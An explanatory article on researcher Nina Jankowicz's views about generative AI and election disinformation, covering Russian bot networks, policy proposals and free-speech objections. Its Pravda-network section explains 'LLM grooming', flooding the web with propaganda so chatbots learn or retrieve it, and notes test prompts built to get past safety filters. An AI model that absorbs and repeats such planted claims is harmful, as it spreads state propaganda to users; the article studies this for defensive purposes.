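# Nina Jankowicz on generative AI and disinformation in the 2024 elections

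## Who is Nina Jankowicz, and what did she say about AI before the 2024 US vote?

Nina Jankowicz is an American researcher and writer who studies disinformation (false or misleading information spread deliberately) and specialises in Russia. In 2022 she briefly led a US government advisory board on disinformation, and in 2024 she co-founded a non-profit, the American Sunlight Project. Before the presidential election of 5 November 2024, interviewers asked her how generative AI (software that produces text, images, audio or video on request) might affect the vote. She expected machine-written text to play a larger part than convincing fake video. She also said repeatedly that the United States had let its defences against disinformation weaken, a problem that had little to do with software.

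### Career

Jankowicz started out in democracy support. The podcast host Damiani recounts in *Nina Jankowicz* that she managed programmes for Russia and Belarus at the National Democratic Institute, a Washington non-profit. In 2016–17 she advised Ukraine's foreign ministry on communications under a Fulbright fellowship, a US government exchange grant. She was twenty-eight and working in Kyiv in the summer of 2017, according to The New Yorker's *Is Russian Meddling as Dangerous as We Think?*. By then Ukraine was a regular target of Russian influence operations, which are organised efforts, often by a state and often disguised, to shape what a public believes or does.

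Her first book, *How to Lose the Information War*, followed in 2020. She traces Russian campaigns through Estonia, Georgia, Poland, the Czech Republic, Ukraine (together with the Netherlands) and the United States, and argues that the best protection is an educated public that can judge its media. The book came out more than two years before ChatGPT, so she had explained how these campaigns work before generative AI was a public concern.

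The Department of Homeland Security appointed Jankowicz executive director of its new Disinformation Governance Board in March 2022 and announced the board in late April. The board was meant to coordinate the department's work on disinformation and spread good practice. It was advisory and had no enforcement power. Republican politicians and conservative media attacked it as a censorship office, a charge she denies. The department paused the board, and she resigned on 18 May. Alejandro Mayorkas, the Homeland Security secretary, disbanded it in August. In PBS News Hour's *Women face new sexual harassment with deepfake pornography* (2023), she called dissolving the board a mistake and blamed "lies and disinformation about the board and about me".

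That history gives her a personal stake in one of her main arguments, that political attacks on people who study disinformation have left the country exposed to it. It also gives her first-hand knowledge of how such attacks work.

From 2022 to 2024, Jankowicz was vice-president of the Centre for Information Resilience, a British social enterprise that works against disinformation, according to the biography in Open to Debate's *Nina Jankowicz*. TIME named her one of the hundred most influential people in AI in 2023. Her next organisation, the American Sunlight Project, started in April 2024, when lawsuits, subpoenas and threats were driving other researchers out of the field. *New Group Joins the Political Fight Over Disinformation Online* (Myers, 2024) quotes an interview in which she complained that researchers' institutions either forbade them to answer their critics or answered too weakly.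 She was still running the American Sunlight Project in November 2026, when she discussed that year's midterm elections with The Steady State (2026) in *America Has Disarmed Against Disinformation*.

### Statements from June 2023 to July 2024

Jankowicz's comments on AI in 2023 began with her own experience. In June she wrote in *The Atlantic* about finding herself in pornographic deepfakes. Deepfakes are audio, images or video made or altered with AI to show people saying or doing things they did not. She told PBS News Hour the same week that Russia, China and Iran would in future use such material against women in US office "because it works". She gave no date, so the 2024 campaign is only a partial test of that prediction.

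The interviewer also asked about cheap fakes, misleading media made without AI, for instance by cutting, slowing or mislabelling real footage. Jankowicz replied that, like the deepfakes, they were meant to suggest that somebody is unfit for public life. So in this early interview she was already describing AI as one of several means to that end.

Jankowicz's essay "The Coming Flood of Disinformation" appeared in *Foreign Affairs* on 7 February 2024, about two weeks after voters in New Hampshire received phone calls imitating Joe Biden. The three passages that open Political Wire's digest from the same day, *The Coming Flood of Disinformation* (2024), are about politics and do not mention AI. In the first, Jankowicz judges US democracy less safe than it was when Russia interfered in the 2016 election. In the second, she writes that disinformation was never exclusively foreign, but "its use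 by domestic politicians and grifters has ballooned in recent years", and that Congress has failed to pass even modest transparency rules for social media companies and online advertisers.

In the third passage, Jankowicz argues that many people, conservatives in particular, have used false or misleading claims to invent a vast government censorship regime. She says fear of this imagined regime chills academic research, breaks up cooperation between government and companies, and halts official responses. The result, in her words, is an information system "riper for manipulation than ever". Each step concerns people and institutions, and the argument in the three passages would stand even if AI did not exist. These passages alone don't show how much of the whole essay is about AI.

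Jankowicz gave her fullest assessment of AI before the vote in a July 2024 interview with PEN America, an organisation that defends free expression. She said Russia had relied on troll armies and bots (automated accounts) in 2016, but that this kind of coordinated fakery had since become harder to pull off. As an example of the newer approach, she cited an American who had fled to Russia and was using generative AI to fill websites that posed as local US news outlets. She said readers now needed to recognise when a plausible local newspaper was fake, rather than spot bots.

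When the interviewer then asked whether the danger from deepfakes and generative AI was overblown, as some experts thought, Jankowicz gave a mixed answer.

Jankowicz thought operatives were more likely to use large language models, the systems behind chatbots that produce human-sounding text, than "super convincing deepfake videos, audio or images". Part of her reasoning was that people had heard a lot about fake video and were "pretty well primed" to be careful with it, but had no way to tell when a machine had written ordinary text, unless a careless operator left the prompt in the final version.

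Jankowicz also said AI would make foreign operations harder to detect. Investigators had exposed many of them because the writers made mistakes typical of non-native English speakers. "That's not going to happen anymore", she said. She was most worried that an adversary could now also produce text without such mistakes in bulk and tailor it to the communities most likely to respond.

Jankowicz is right that fluent text removes one clue for detecting disinformation, but investigators can also follow money, web hosting and the behaviour of accounts. The largest Russian case of that autumn came to light through funding. Her claim about audiences is less well supported, because she cited no measurement of how well people resist fake video.

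She also warned those who already thought the fears exaggerated that it was only July, and that anyone who had an explosive deepfake and a way to spread it fast would save it for later. A fake released in the last days before a vote leaves reporters too little time to debunk it. Jankowicz did not mention it in the interview, but there was a precedent in Slovakia, where a damaging audio recording of a party leader spread on Facebook two days before the 2023 election, as Biddle wrote in *How AI is supercharging political disinformation ops*. Jankowicz concluded that "the jury is out", that "the concerns about AI are somewhat overblown", and that the country should prepare for them anyway.

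### The last weeks before the vote

On 23 September 2024 Jankowicz took part in WBUR's hour-long public radio programme *How Russia is trying to influence the 2024 election* (2024). It was prompted by a US Justice Department indictment charging two employees of RT, the Russian state broadcaster, with secretly putting some $10 million into Tenet Media, a YouTube venture that hired popular right-wing American commentators. The commentators said they had not known where the money came from.

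When asked for more evidence of Russian activity, Jankowicz named networks of bots on X and Doppelganger, a long-running operation that builds copies of real news websites. AI came up only in passing, as something that "sometimes" generated the headlines and articles on the Doppelganger sites. Tenet owed its reach to human stars with their own audiences. Jankowicz told the host, Meghna Chakrabarti, that she didn't "see a Russian bear behind every content creator", and admitted that she would never have guessed from Tenet's videos that Russia was paying for them.

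She also commented on AI as a defence. Chakrabarti played a clip of Kent Walker, a senior Google executive, telling senators that the share of YouTube views going to videos that broke the rules had fallen from one in a hundred to one in a thousand, largely because of AI detection. Jankowicz objected that YouTube had meanwhile loosened its rules and no longer acted on claims that the 2020 election was rigged. This is a good objection because looser rules reduce the number of violations even if the videos stay the same. It does not show that the detection tools failed, and Walker's figures alone do not show how much of the fall came from detection and how much from the looser rules.

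Jankowicz's sharpest disagreement of the hour was with Gavin Wilde, a former National Security Council official at the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington research institute. Wilde argued that there is plenty of proof of Russian attempts but little of their impact, and that alarm about Russian operations serves as advertising for the people who run them. Jankowicz accepted that votes may not change, but she was concerned that false content, foreign or domestic, was radicalising some people to violence. She pointed to the lies about herself, which had begun online, moved into traditional media and ended in threats against her family. On this view, fakes could have done harm even if none swung the election. Asked whether the country was better protected than in 2016 or 2020, she found it hard to say, though she was "not particularly optimistic".

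On 2 October 2024, five weeks before the election, Jankowicz moderated a PEN America panel on online disinformation. PEN America published two accounts of the panel, but most of the judgments on AI in them are other people's because she was moderating. In a list of trends that worried the participants, PEN America reported a shared view that it was too soon to declare victory or defeat over AI's danger to the election. On AI, Jankowicz herself discussed the liar's dividend, the benefit a person gains by dismissing real evidence as fake when convincing fakes are known to exist.

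She gave two examples. Donald Trump had claimed that the real crowds at Kamala Harris's rallies were AI-generated. Mark Robinson, the Republican candidate for governor of North Carolina, had made the same claim about offensive posts reported to have appeared under his name on pornographic forums. Jankowicz proposed to "leave those facts there" on Robinson and let the audience judge.

Robinson's case is the standard form, in which someone disowns damaging material, whereas Trump attacked evidence that favoured an opponent. According to the second account from PEN America, supporters who doubt that Harris draws crowds may later doubt that she could have won. The article does not put this reasoning in quotation marks, so it may be the writer's rather than Jankowicz's. Neither politician needed an AI tool, because it was enough that the public had heard of such tools. Jankowicz cited no evidence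 of how many people believed either man.

In July, Jankowicz had taken some comfort from the public's wariness of fake images and audio. The liar's dividend complicates that view, because people who have learned to distrust striking recordings may also distrust genuine ones. Roberta Braga, founder of the Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas, said on the panel that people who question false information were also questioning credible information.

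Braga did not expect AI to be a game-changer in "duping" people into beliefs they did not already hold. She thought manipulators would use it for familiar methods such as fear-mongering and cherry-picking. Samuel Woolley of the University of Pittsburgh cautioned that there was little data behind the newer claim that fears about AI had been overblown, which he saw as a backlash against earlier predictions of disaster. Brett Neely, who edited NPR's disinformation coverage, called the liar's dividend the most significant part of the AI revolution so far. Tiffany Hsu of *The New York Times* reported that Russia, China and Iran were using more AI. She also worried about the number of obviously fake pictures circulating about Haitian immigrants in Ohio, which fooled few people familiar with the technology but turned the targeting of a community into a joke.

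Jankowicz discussed the election at length on two podcasts that autumn. One was an 88-minute interview on Damiani's *Urgent Futures*. Its description lists the impact of AI in elections as one of the topics, but the episode page has no transcript. The other was In Reality's *X, Lies, and Video Fakes in the 2024 Election*, which she recorded with Yoel Roth, Twitter's former head of content moderation, before a University of Chicago class on 14 October. Neither episode's published summary includes a specific judgment on AI from her.

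There is also no readily traceable comment from her on the best-known AI fakes of the period, including the Slovak recording, the New Hampshire robocalls, and the video with an imitation of Harris's voice that Elon Musk shared in July (Swenson, *Elon Musk shares video with AI-generated voice of Kamala Harris*, 2024). The Brennan Center's *Preparing to Fight AI-Backed Voter Suppression* (2024) describes the robocalls as the first large-scale use of a cloned voice to deter American voters. Jankowicz may well have discussed these fakes somewhere, but her known position before the vote rests on general remarks about text, timing and denial.

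## Does AI give influence operations new tactics, or more of the old ones?

Jankowicz seems to think that AI mainly expands the tactics influence operations already had. She doesn't say so outright in any readily traceable statement, so this is an inference from the cases and comparisons she chooses. She came closest in a September 2025 talk in Hamburg. According to live-blogged notes that paraphrase her, she described a ten-year move from troll farms to one person with a chatbot and an image generator. She added that 2024 had still brought plenty of "old school" misinformation, such as hacked documents and paid influencers. In that account, the chatbot replaces the troll farm's staff, but the work stays much the same.

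She made a similar comparison in January 2026, when WIRED asked her about a paper on "swarms" of AI accounts that coordinate with one another. FlowingData's *Disinformation swarms* (2026) quotes her answer: "Russian troll farms on steroids".

Other statements fit less well with the view that AI mainly scales up old tactics, so if Jankowicz holds it, she makes at least one exception. In early 2025 she twice called the scale of a Russian network "unprecedented", and the American Sunlight Project named a technique that it said researchers had barely studied.

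Many specialists thought the same before the US vote. In October 2024, Jackson and Conroy (2024) reported in *Apocalypse later?* an emerging consensus that AI's main short-term effect would be to make existing threats more common and let more people carry them out. They had interviewed nine practitioners, surveyed a larger group and held an expert forum in January 2024.

### What AI changes at each step

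An operation starts with a divisive issue. AI can help here by sorting data on potential audiences, as Saab describes in *Manufacturing Deceit* (2024), but it does not supply the grievance. City Desk's *A Russian fake news ring was struggling. Then it targeted USAID* (2025) describes a fake video that drew more than 4 million views on X while Elon Musk was already attacking USAID, the US foreign aid agency. Jankowicz told the outlet that the Kremlin and its media allies had been trying to demonise USAID for over a decade. The ring succeeded by joining an argument Americans were already having. DiResta's *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again* discusses a similar case, in which suspected Chinese accounts posted about electricity prices and data centres, which already worried many Americans.

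AI saves the most labour in writing and translating. RAND researchers explained in PolitiFact's *How generative AI could help foreign adversaries* that campaigns in the 2010s needed people at every stage, and that their repetitive messages helped investigators catch them. A language model can reword the same message hundreds of times and translate it. *Written evidence submitted by Nina Jankowicz*, which the UK House of Commons Foreign Affairs Committee dates to December 2025, cites a Chinese operation that used ChatGPT to translate propaganda into Spanish for Latin America. One of the experts whom Jackson and Conroy consulted thought AI's role in a text-message campaign would be "minimal", because a hundred wage workers could write the texts.

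AI also makes false identities easier to create. Investigators can find the original of a portrait taken from a stock-photo site, but a generated face has no original. In July 2024 the US Justice Department and its partners disrupted a Russian bot farm built with AI, which CSIS discusses in *A Russian Bot Farm Used AI to Lie to Americans. What Now?* But AI cannot backdate an account or give it ten years of posts and real followers.

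Distribution is harder to judge. Software could post and repost automatically long before generative AI, and readers have no more attention to give now. Jackson and Conroy give the example of political text messages, which worked well in 2020 but which many voters treated as spam by 2024. AI does make automated accounts less conspicuous, because each can write its own replies. According to USC Viterbi's *USC Study Finds AI Agents Can Autonomously Coordinate Propaganda Campaigns* (2026), even simple AI agents can now amplify one another and push a shared story without human direction. Older bots followed fixed scripts, so coordination is another job that people no longer have to do. The study demonstrates what agents can do, and it came sixteen months after the 2024 election.

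The last step is to get real people to repeat the message, and by 2024 AI had changed this step the least. Russia paid commentators through Tenet Media, and in her evidence Jankowicz describes that money as "simply adding fuel to the fire", because they were already making divisive videos.

### The two networks on X

The American Sunlight Project published its first large study of Russian accounts, "Sleeper Agents", in October 2024, a month before the election. Its researchers analysed nearly 1,200 accounts on X that had produced more than 100 million posts by July, according to AFP's *'Sleeper agent' bots on X fuel US election misinformation, study says* (2024). They inferred that the accounts were automated because they reposted overt Russian propaganda within 60 seconds of its appearance and posted hundreds of times a day. Some accounts were up to fifteen years old. The researchers could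 not identify who ran the network, and X's restrictions on data made the network's reach hard to measure.

Neither AFP's account nor Jankowicz's summary suggests that the network used generative AI. Reposting requires no new text, the fake personas used pictures from stock-photo sites such as Shutterstock, and some of the accounts are much older than ChatGPT. The study is therefore good evidence that old methods were still in use in 2024, but it doesn't show what AI adds to them.

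Jankowicz's evidence to Parliament describes "over 100 million posts on divisive issues", but the total appears to count everything the accounts posted, and AFP reports that some regularly posted about sport and cryptocurrency as cover. The figure also doesn't measure how many views the posts received.

A Clemson University study provides a better test of AI from the same campaign. In *Digital Yard Signs*, Linvill and Warren (2024) found at least 686 accounts that used language models to reply to real users. The accounts posed as conservatives and attacked Republican candidates in primaries and Democrats in general elections. Few people liked or reposted the replies, but anyone reading the original threads might see them. Posting only replies therefore guaranteed the network some views with little effort. The tactic is old, and AI made each reply look newly written.

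EcoBoost, a network the American Sunlight Project exposed in March 2025, is of the same type. The project identified 636 accounts, active since at least mid-2024, that posed as environmentalists and replied in bulk to discussions of climate change, AI policy and regulation. They mostly targeted left-leaning users with left-wing talking points. The network used generative AI to write text in several languages and create hundreds of photorealistic images that made the accounts look human. The researchers linked it to Matryoshka, a Russian operation. Gilbert's *A Pro-Russia Disinformation Campaign Is Using Free AI Tools* reports that Matryoshka used consumer AI tools to multiply its output on already contentious subjects.

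Careless mistakes exposed EcoBoost, as some accounts posted snippets of code, stray Russian characters and mistranslated words. In July 2024 Jankowicz had expected such mistakes to disappear, except where a careless operator left a prompt in the text. EcoBoost shows that this exception covers many cases, at least among cheaply run networks. Researchers can only study the operations they catch, so more careful ones may still be running.

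Jankowicz said when announcing the findings that bad actors were using AI to manipulate opinion "at an unprecedented scale", but EcoBoost does not support that claim. EcoBoost had about half as many accounts as the Sleeper Agents network, which apparently needed no generative AI, and the announcement does not include a figure for how many people saw EcoBoost's posts.

### The Pravda network and LLM grooming

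The Pravda network is a harder case for the scale view, because its main audience may not be human. VIGINUM, the French government's service against foreign information operations, first described the wider system in February 2024. A year later, the American Sunlight Project's *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025) counted 97 distinct sites across 182 domains and subdomains. The sites only republish material from Russian state media and pro-Russian Telegram channels, which they translate automatically.

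To estimate the output, the researchers took a random sample of ten sites and counted the articles each published in 48 hours. The mean was 213.4. They multiplied it by 97 sites to get 20,273 articles every two days, or more than 3.6 million a year. (The multiplication actually gives about 20,700; their figure matches 95 sites. The slip makes little difference.)

A bigger problem is how much the sites vary. One Serbian-language site published 1,112 of the 2,134 articles in the sample, and without it the same method gives about 2 million a year. But the sample missed some of the busiest sites. The one aimed at the United States published 3,474 articles in 48 hours, more than all ten sampled sites together. So 3.6 million is a fair rough estimate and may well be low, but it is a count of web pages, many of them copies of the same article.

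Hardly anyone reads the sites. The US site had 955 visits in December 2024, lasting 29 seconds on average. The median Telegram channel in the network had eight subscribers. The sites have no search function, their scrolling often fails, and their translations contain errors such as "BRIKS" for BRICS, the group of emerging economies. The researchers concluded that the most likely audience was software, because the network publishes so much and does so little for human readers.

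They used the term LLM grooming for filling the web with propaganda so that large language models learn or retrieve it and repeat it. An operator would publish the same claim at many web addresses, and crawlers, the programs that collect web pages for search engines and AI companies, would pick up the copies. Riddle, an online journal on Russian affairs, distinguishes two routes by which the claim could then reach a chatbot.

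- During training, the pages enter the text from which a model learns, and repetition makes the claim look widely supported. Developers can blunt this by removing duplicates, but outsiders rarely know how thoroughly they do it.
- After release, a chatbot that searches the web finds one of the pages while answering a question and uses it as a source.

A user then reads the claim in the chatbot's own even tone and may never see the website it came from.

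The evidence that the network was intended to groom language models is circumstantial, and no document or insider has confirmed that purpose. The network began in February 2023, three months after ChatGPT's release, and VIGINUM had found that its sites were built to rank well in search engines. The American Sunlight Project also offered two other explanations, which could be true at the same time: saturating the web with pro-Russian material, and exposing people to a claim from several apparent sources, since repetition makes claims more believable. The project's researchers wrote that the network "may have been custom-built" to flood language models. Jankowicz was more definite in her evidence to Parliament, saying that the sites publish "in order to" groom them.

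All tests of the effect came after the 2024 election, and their results conflict. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* first reported in March 2025 that NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, had put 15 false claims from the network to ten leading chatbots. The chatbots repeated the claims in 33.55% of responses, debunked them in 48.22% and gave no answer in the rest, according to Techdirt's *Automated 'Pravda' Propaganda Network Retooled To Embed Pro-Russian Narratives*. NewsGuard pointed out that the network only republishes falsehoods from elsewhere, so a chatbot that repeats one could have taken it directly from Russian state media.

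*LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a study in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*, found a much lower figure. On 22 April 2025, its researchers entered 13 prompts into ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2, four times from Manchester and four times from Bern, producing 416 responses. Only 21 (5%) supported a false claim. Thirty-four responses (8%) cited a Pravda site, nearly all of them from Copilot, and only four of these used the link to support the false claim.

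All or almost all of the citations appeared in answers to narrow questions about details that mainstream outlets had not covered. The researchers blame data voids, subjects with so little reliable material that a search turns up poor sources. They also criticise NewsGuard for withholding its full set of prompts, choosing obscure questions designed to get past safety filters, and counting some answers even though they flagged a claim as disinformation.

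These strong criticisms make 33% a bad guide to what an ordinary user would see. But the data-void explanation weakens the grooming theory less than the study's title implies. An operator can fill a void on purpose, or create one by inventing a story that nobody else has covered. Lawfare gives the example of the "Vuni Palace hotel and casino" in Cyprus, a search term now tied to the false claim that Volodymyr Zelensky bought the property with stolen aid. The study shows that success was rare and confined to obscure topics in April 2025, but it does not rule out deliberate attempts. It was also small and entirely in English, and the researchers call it preliminary.

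In her Hamburg talk, Jankowicz described the same mechanism working without a propagandist. An Indian news outlet published an AI-generated article with an invented quotation from her, and other AI systems then repeated it as true. She called this an AI content ouroboros, after the snake that eats its own tail.

Grooming is mostly an old tactic. The American Sunlight Project compares it to search engine optimisation, which website owners have practised since the 1990s, and propagandists have long planted stories in obscure outlets so that better-known ones would pick them up. But planted stories used to need a journalist, politician or influencer to spread them to the public, and that person had to be fooled, paid or already sympathetic. Now a chatbot can repeat them to someone who asked a neutral question. This is a new way to reach the public that a larger troll farm would not have created,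 though the evidence so far shows only a small amount of propaganda reaching people this way.

### Efficiency and persuasion

The fullest support for the scale view comes from outside the United States. For *Generative Propaganda*, Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues (2025) interviewed 72 people in Taiwan and India, for 64 hours in all. In Taiwan they spoke to fact-checkers, journalists and officials around the January 2024 election. In India, just after that year's vote, they also spoke to influencers, consultants and advertisers who make political content. The fieldwork predates the US election.

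Fact-checkers and journalists in both countries had expected deceptive deepfakes but saw few. Indian creators often made their use of AI obvious, partly to avoid legal trouble and damage to their reputations. AI was useful for its efficiency, making it easier to work across more languages and formats and to avoid detection. A practice called "AIPasta" uses AI to reword a message so that copies look like independent opinions.

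This agrees closely with Jankowicz's emphasis on text over fake video, but Daepp and colleagues do not treat efficiency as a reason for less concern. The social pressures that restrained Indian consultants do little to restrain a foreign operator who wants to produce a lot of content. Interviews can also miss some uses of AI, because people describe only those they noticed and are willing to admit.

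Later casework supports the same conclusion. *Cheap Tricks* (Sadek and Fulde-Hardy, November 2025), a report from the network-analysis company Graphika, found that AI had made influence campaigns faster and larger while the quality of their content stayed low.

The best argument that AI changes more than scale concerns persuasion. In 2024 Jackson and Conroy judged that AI made production faster but not much more persuasive, partly based on research with GPT-3, a model from 2020. They allowed that newer models might change this. Saab wrote that messages tailored to individual people's profiles are more likely to change their attitudes, although Jackson and Conroy note that studies of narrowly targeted political advertising have had mixed findings. A troll farm could never have written a different message for every voter, even by hiring more people. If AI let operators do that cheaply, and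 the messages worked, it would be a new tactic.

In *AI bot swarms threaten to undermine democracy*, Marcus, Schroeder and Kunst make a related argument about groups. They compare a swarm of AI accounts to a coordinated social organism, and earlier bot networks to a megaphone. Such a swarm could fake a majority and adjust as people responded. Jankowicz compared this prospect to troll farms, but her comparison understates it. Troll farms did fake grassroots support, but they could not hold thousands of conversations at once and change course in all of them.

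The hard part for an operator is getting people into the conversation. Most people hang up on robocalls, and one practitioner Jackson and Conroy interviewed doubted that AI would help: "Unless AI can pretend to be your brother, the call doesn't matter."

A swarm could get around this by replying where people are already talking. The accounts that Linvill and Warren studied did this in 2024, but few users responded. An operator who wants a real exchange has to get people to talk politics with a stranger or a machine, and making text easier to produce does not solve that problem.

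## What did she ask platforms, AI companies and governments to do?

Before the November 2024 election, Jankowicz mostly wanted Congress to pass oversight and transparency laws for technology companies and to stop investigating disinformation researchers. She began making requests of AI companies in February 2025, with the American Sunlight Project's work on the Pravda network. Much of what she has proposed since the election, such as funding for journalism and education, is not specific to generative AI.

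### Platforms

Jankowicz (2024) wrote in *Under the Microscope*, her June statement to the House Small Business Committee, that platforms are private businesses with terms of service "they can implement how they choose". She wanted oversight and transparency rules, but did not ask for a law forcing platforms to remove false posts. She blamed the lack of such rules on Congress's "continued dereliction of duty" and argued that without them, the public depended on academic researchers to learn how information travels online.

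Jankowicz criticized platforms' own enforcement more sharply after the vote. In April 2025 she told a House subcommittee that the US government had "bullied tech platforms into rolling back already paltry protections" (Jankowicz, *Censorship-Industrial Complex*, 2025). That November, she told the House of Commons Foreign Affairs Committee that hostile states were going "back to basics" because platforms had retreated from moderation (*Disinformation diplomacy*, 2025).

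Her example was the Sleeper Agents network on X, a platform whose owner had promised to get rid of bots. More than 800 of the network's roughly 1,100 accounts were still active a year after her organisation exposed them, and they had posted over 11.1 million times in the past year. That is about 38 posts a day for each active account, well below the hundreds a day that the project reported in 2024, so the network may have slowed down.

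Researchers need the platform's data to find such a network, and Jankowicz told the House subcommittee that members should be "ensuring access to data" instead of attacking researchers. Even with full access, researchers can only describe a network, and the platform decides whether to remove it.

The European Union's Digital Services Act, which sets duties for large platforms, already gives approved researchers a right to some of this data. In April 2025 Jankowicz urged the European Parliament to resist US pressure to weaken the law, according to *Biden Disinformation Czar Backs Foreign Penalties Against American Platforms*, an article by the Foundation for Freedom Online, an advocacy group hostile to her work.

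The same article quotes her telling Canadian legislators that she was "in favor of fining the platforms", especially over "illegal or hateful content". The House of Commons of Canada lists her as a witness in a study of Russian interference that followed a motion of 19 September 2024, so she may have said this before or after the US election. Her position here goes further than her June statement, because a platform that faces fines is no longer entirely free to apply its rules as it chooses.

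### AI companies

The American Sunlight Project's Pravda report criticises companies for not disclosing what is in their training data and for having few apparent guardrails to keep propaganda out, but it does not end with a list of demands. In its press release, the group asks governments, civil society and the private sector for more transparency and oversight of AI training systems. Its web post *NEW REPORT* (2025) also calls for "more robust safeguards on training datasets and LLMs alike". None of these calls specifies which sites a company should exclude or who should inspect the data.

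In March 2025 Jankowicz and Annie Newport wrote about the Pravda network in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Jankowicz cited the article to Congress as evidence that chatbots were quoting Pravda sites. In July, Freuden, Jankowicz and Marcus (2025) made a more technical request in *Bad Actors are Grooming LLMs to Produce Falsehoods*, for which they tested two OpenAI models. GPT-4o cited Pravda content in five of seven cases and o3 in two of seven, although both could describe the network accurately when asked.

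GPT-4o rejected the well-known lie that Ukraine staged the Bucha massacre. But when asked about the April 2025 missile strikes on the city of Sumy, it cited a Pravda article from October 2024. Seven prompts are too few to give a reliable error rate, but the errors show why Freuden and colleagues want systems that can evaluate news sources and check their own answers. They concede that this may take "a fundamental rethink", so it is more a research goal than a rule companies could adopt immediately.

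A simpler safeguard is a list of known propaganda sites for the software to ignore. When a chatbot searches the live web, the company can block a site immediately. It is harder to remove what a model learned from a page during training, and the surest way is to retrain the model without that page. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) reports an audit that found Pravda content in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use as training data.

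A report in the AI Incident Database warns that even if a company blocks Pravda's own sites, copies of the same false claims could still get in through other channels. Someone must also decide which sites to block, which is easy for a network that only republishes Russian propaganda but much harder for a partisan outlet that mixes reporting with errors.

Jankowicz gave AI companies some credit in November 2025, telling the British committee that they were trying to put up "firewalls" against people who use their models for disinformation. In one such case, OpenAI says it banned a group of ChatGPT accounts that very likely came from Russia. The operators wrote their prompts in Russian, asked mostly for comments in English, and told ChatGPT to hide any linguistic clues to their nationality. In July 2024, Jankowicz had warned about this use of AI. But a ban works only on the company's own service,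 and operators can switch to a model that anyone can download and run.

### Labels, detectors and the Munich accord

Jankowicz did not ask for labels or other forms of content provenance in her written statements to Congress and the UK Parliament, and the Pravda report's conclusions do not recommend them either. Content provenance means records or marks attached to a file that show where it came from and whether AI made or changed it. But twenty technology companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, TikTok and X, promised to develop tools such as provenance marks in an accord on deceptive AI content in that year's elections, signed at the Munich Security Conference on 16 February 2024. They also promised to try to detect deceptive content on their services and respond to it, and to tell the public how they were doing so.

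The accord covered audio, images and video that faked candidates or officials, or misled people about how to vote. It left out ordinary text, which Jankowicz thought operatives were more likely to use.

Some provenance systems store a signed record with the file, stating which tool made it and what edits followed. Others put a watermark in the image or sound, a faint pattern that software can recognise. A screenshot loses the signed record, and many websites strip it when users upload a file. Watermarks last longer, but heavy editing can damage them. People who run their own models can also leave them out, so a missing record or watermark doesn't show whether a file is AI-generated.

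Even if a mark survives, viewers can learn from it only how a picture was made, not whether it is misleading. In 2024, Meta put its "Made with AI" label on real photographs that their owners had only retouched, then changed the wording to "AI info" after complaints.

Detectors are tools for identifying AI content that carries no mark. OpenAI withdrew its own text detector in July 2023 because of its low accuracy. In the company's tests, it had caught 26% of machine-written texts and wrongly flagged 9% of human ones. If machines wrote 100 of 1,000 posts, a detector with those rates would flag 26 of them and 81 of the 900 human posts, so about three in four flagged posts would be human-written. Even with a more accurate detector, false alarms can outnumber correct flags when machine-written posts are rare.

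The companies kept some of their promises. For example, Meta and TikTok expanded their labelling of AI-made material in the spring of 2024. But the accord was voluntary and included no penalties or outside audit, so there is no agreed way to judge which companies complied. Acting on deceptive content also requires moderation staff and rules, and in January 2025 Meta announced the end of its US fact-checking programme. The accord applied only to the 2024 elections, so it did not oblige companies to keep these measures for the 2026 midterms.

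### Governments

Jankowicz's written evidence for *Disinformation diplomacy*, dated 3 December 2025, sets out five priorities for the British Foreign Office's spending, none of which mentions AI.

First, she wants more money for public-service journalism such as the BBC's international news. She had linked this to chatbots in remarks to Parliament that Pulse Z quotes, saying that there was "a bit less news about Ukraine" and that if the Pravda network filled the gap quickly, language models would cite the Russian view. More reporting would leave fewer such gaps, but it would not help people who never see it or don't trust it.

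Jankowicz's second priority is information literacy. Without it, she says, investment in journalism is "close to worthless". She wants digital training and civics courses that teach people to judge what they read without labelling outlets good or bad. This avoids an official list of approved sources. But teaching takes years, and a course that only warns people about fakes could add to the general distrust that Roberta Braga described before the US vote.

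The third priority is coordination within government and with allies to share information about threats and plan responses. The G7 countries set up a rapid response mechanism for this in 2018. Jankowicz found it useful for sharing information, but found its responses slow and limited because all seven governments must agree before it issues a statement. She suggested moving it to arm's length from governments.

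That might protect it from political changes in each country. But Jankowicz's fourth priority is that hostile states should face consequences, and only governments can impose sanctions or expel diplomats. She praises how Britain communicated after the Salisbury poisoning, the 2018 nerve-agent attack on a former Russian spy. She does not say what penalty a state should face for an influence operation.

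Finally, she asks Britain to work with allies to replace the American money that research and advocacy groups have lost. Her own organisation, the American Sunlight Project, works in this field, so she has an interest in that funding. Reason's *Nina Jankowicz's Defense of Government Censors Is Based on Misinformation* objects that the organisation does not disclose its donors. Jankowicz says she wants to spare them the bullying she has faced. That is a serious reason, given the threats against her, but keeping donors secret is in tension with her demands for transparency from others.

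In her oral evidence, Jankowicz also suggested "know-your-customer" rules for public relations firms, because states hire such firms to get around platforms' defences. Banks already follow such rules, which require them to check who their clients are. If the checks were weak, a state could still hide behind a shell company.

Her list for Congress in April 2025 had been similar, but it included exchange programmes such as the Fulbright instead of consequences for hostile states. As she had before the vote, she called for "robust technology oversight and transparency legislation", but she did not say what a bill should contain. She was still calling for regulation of social media platforms in September 2026, when Rupar (2026), in *Nina Jankowicz on the golden age of disinformation*, quoted her as pessimistic about any recovery without it.

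### The free-speech objection

A government can discourage lawful speech without banning it by funding a private group that rates news outlets. If advertisers follow the ratings, an outlet loses income even though no court has found that it did anything wrong. Reason magazine argues that something like this happened with the Global Disinformation Index, a British non-profit with State Department funding. The index named Reason one of the ten "riskiest" online news outlets and marked down sites for suggesting that Covid-19 may have leaked from a Chinese laboratory, an explanation that the FBI, the CIA and the Energy Department have since come to favour. Jankowicz defended the State Department's grants, saying they were for countering Chinese propaganda, not for censoring American media.

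Critics also doubt that experts can be trusted to identify falsehoods. Reason notes that Jankowicz used the term "fairy tale" for the account that Hunter Biden's laptop came to light at a repair shop. She replied that she had never called the laptop a Russian operation and had only urged voters to be cautious. In Senate testimony, the journalist Weingarten (2025) described the field's outlook as "paternalistic and progressive". A commentary from the American Foreign Policy Council complains that the definition of disinformation "seems to expand daily". A vague term gives officials more room to act against opponents.

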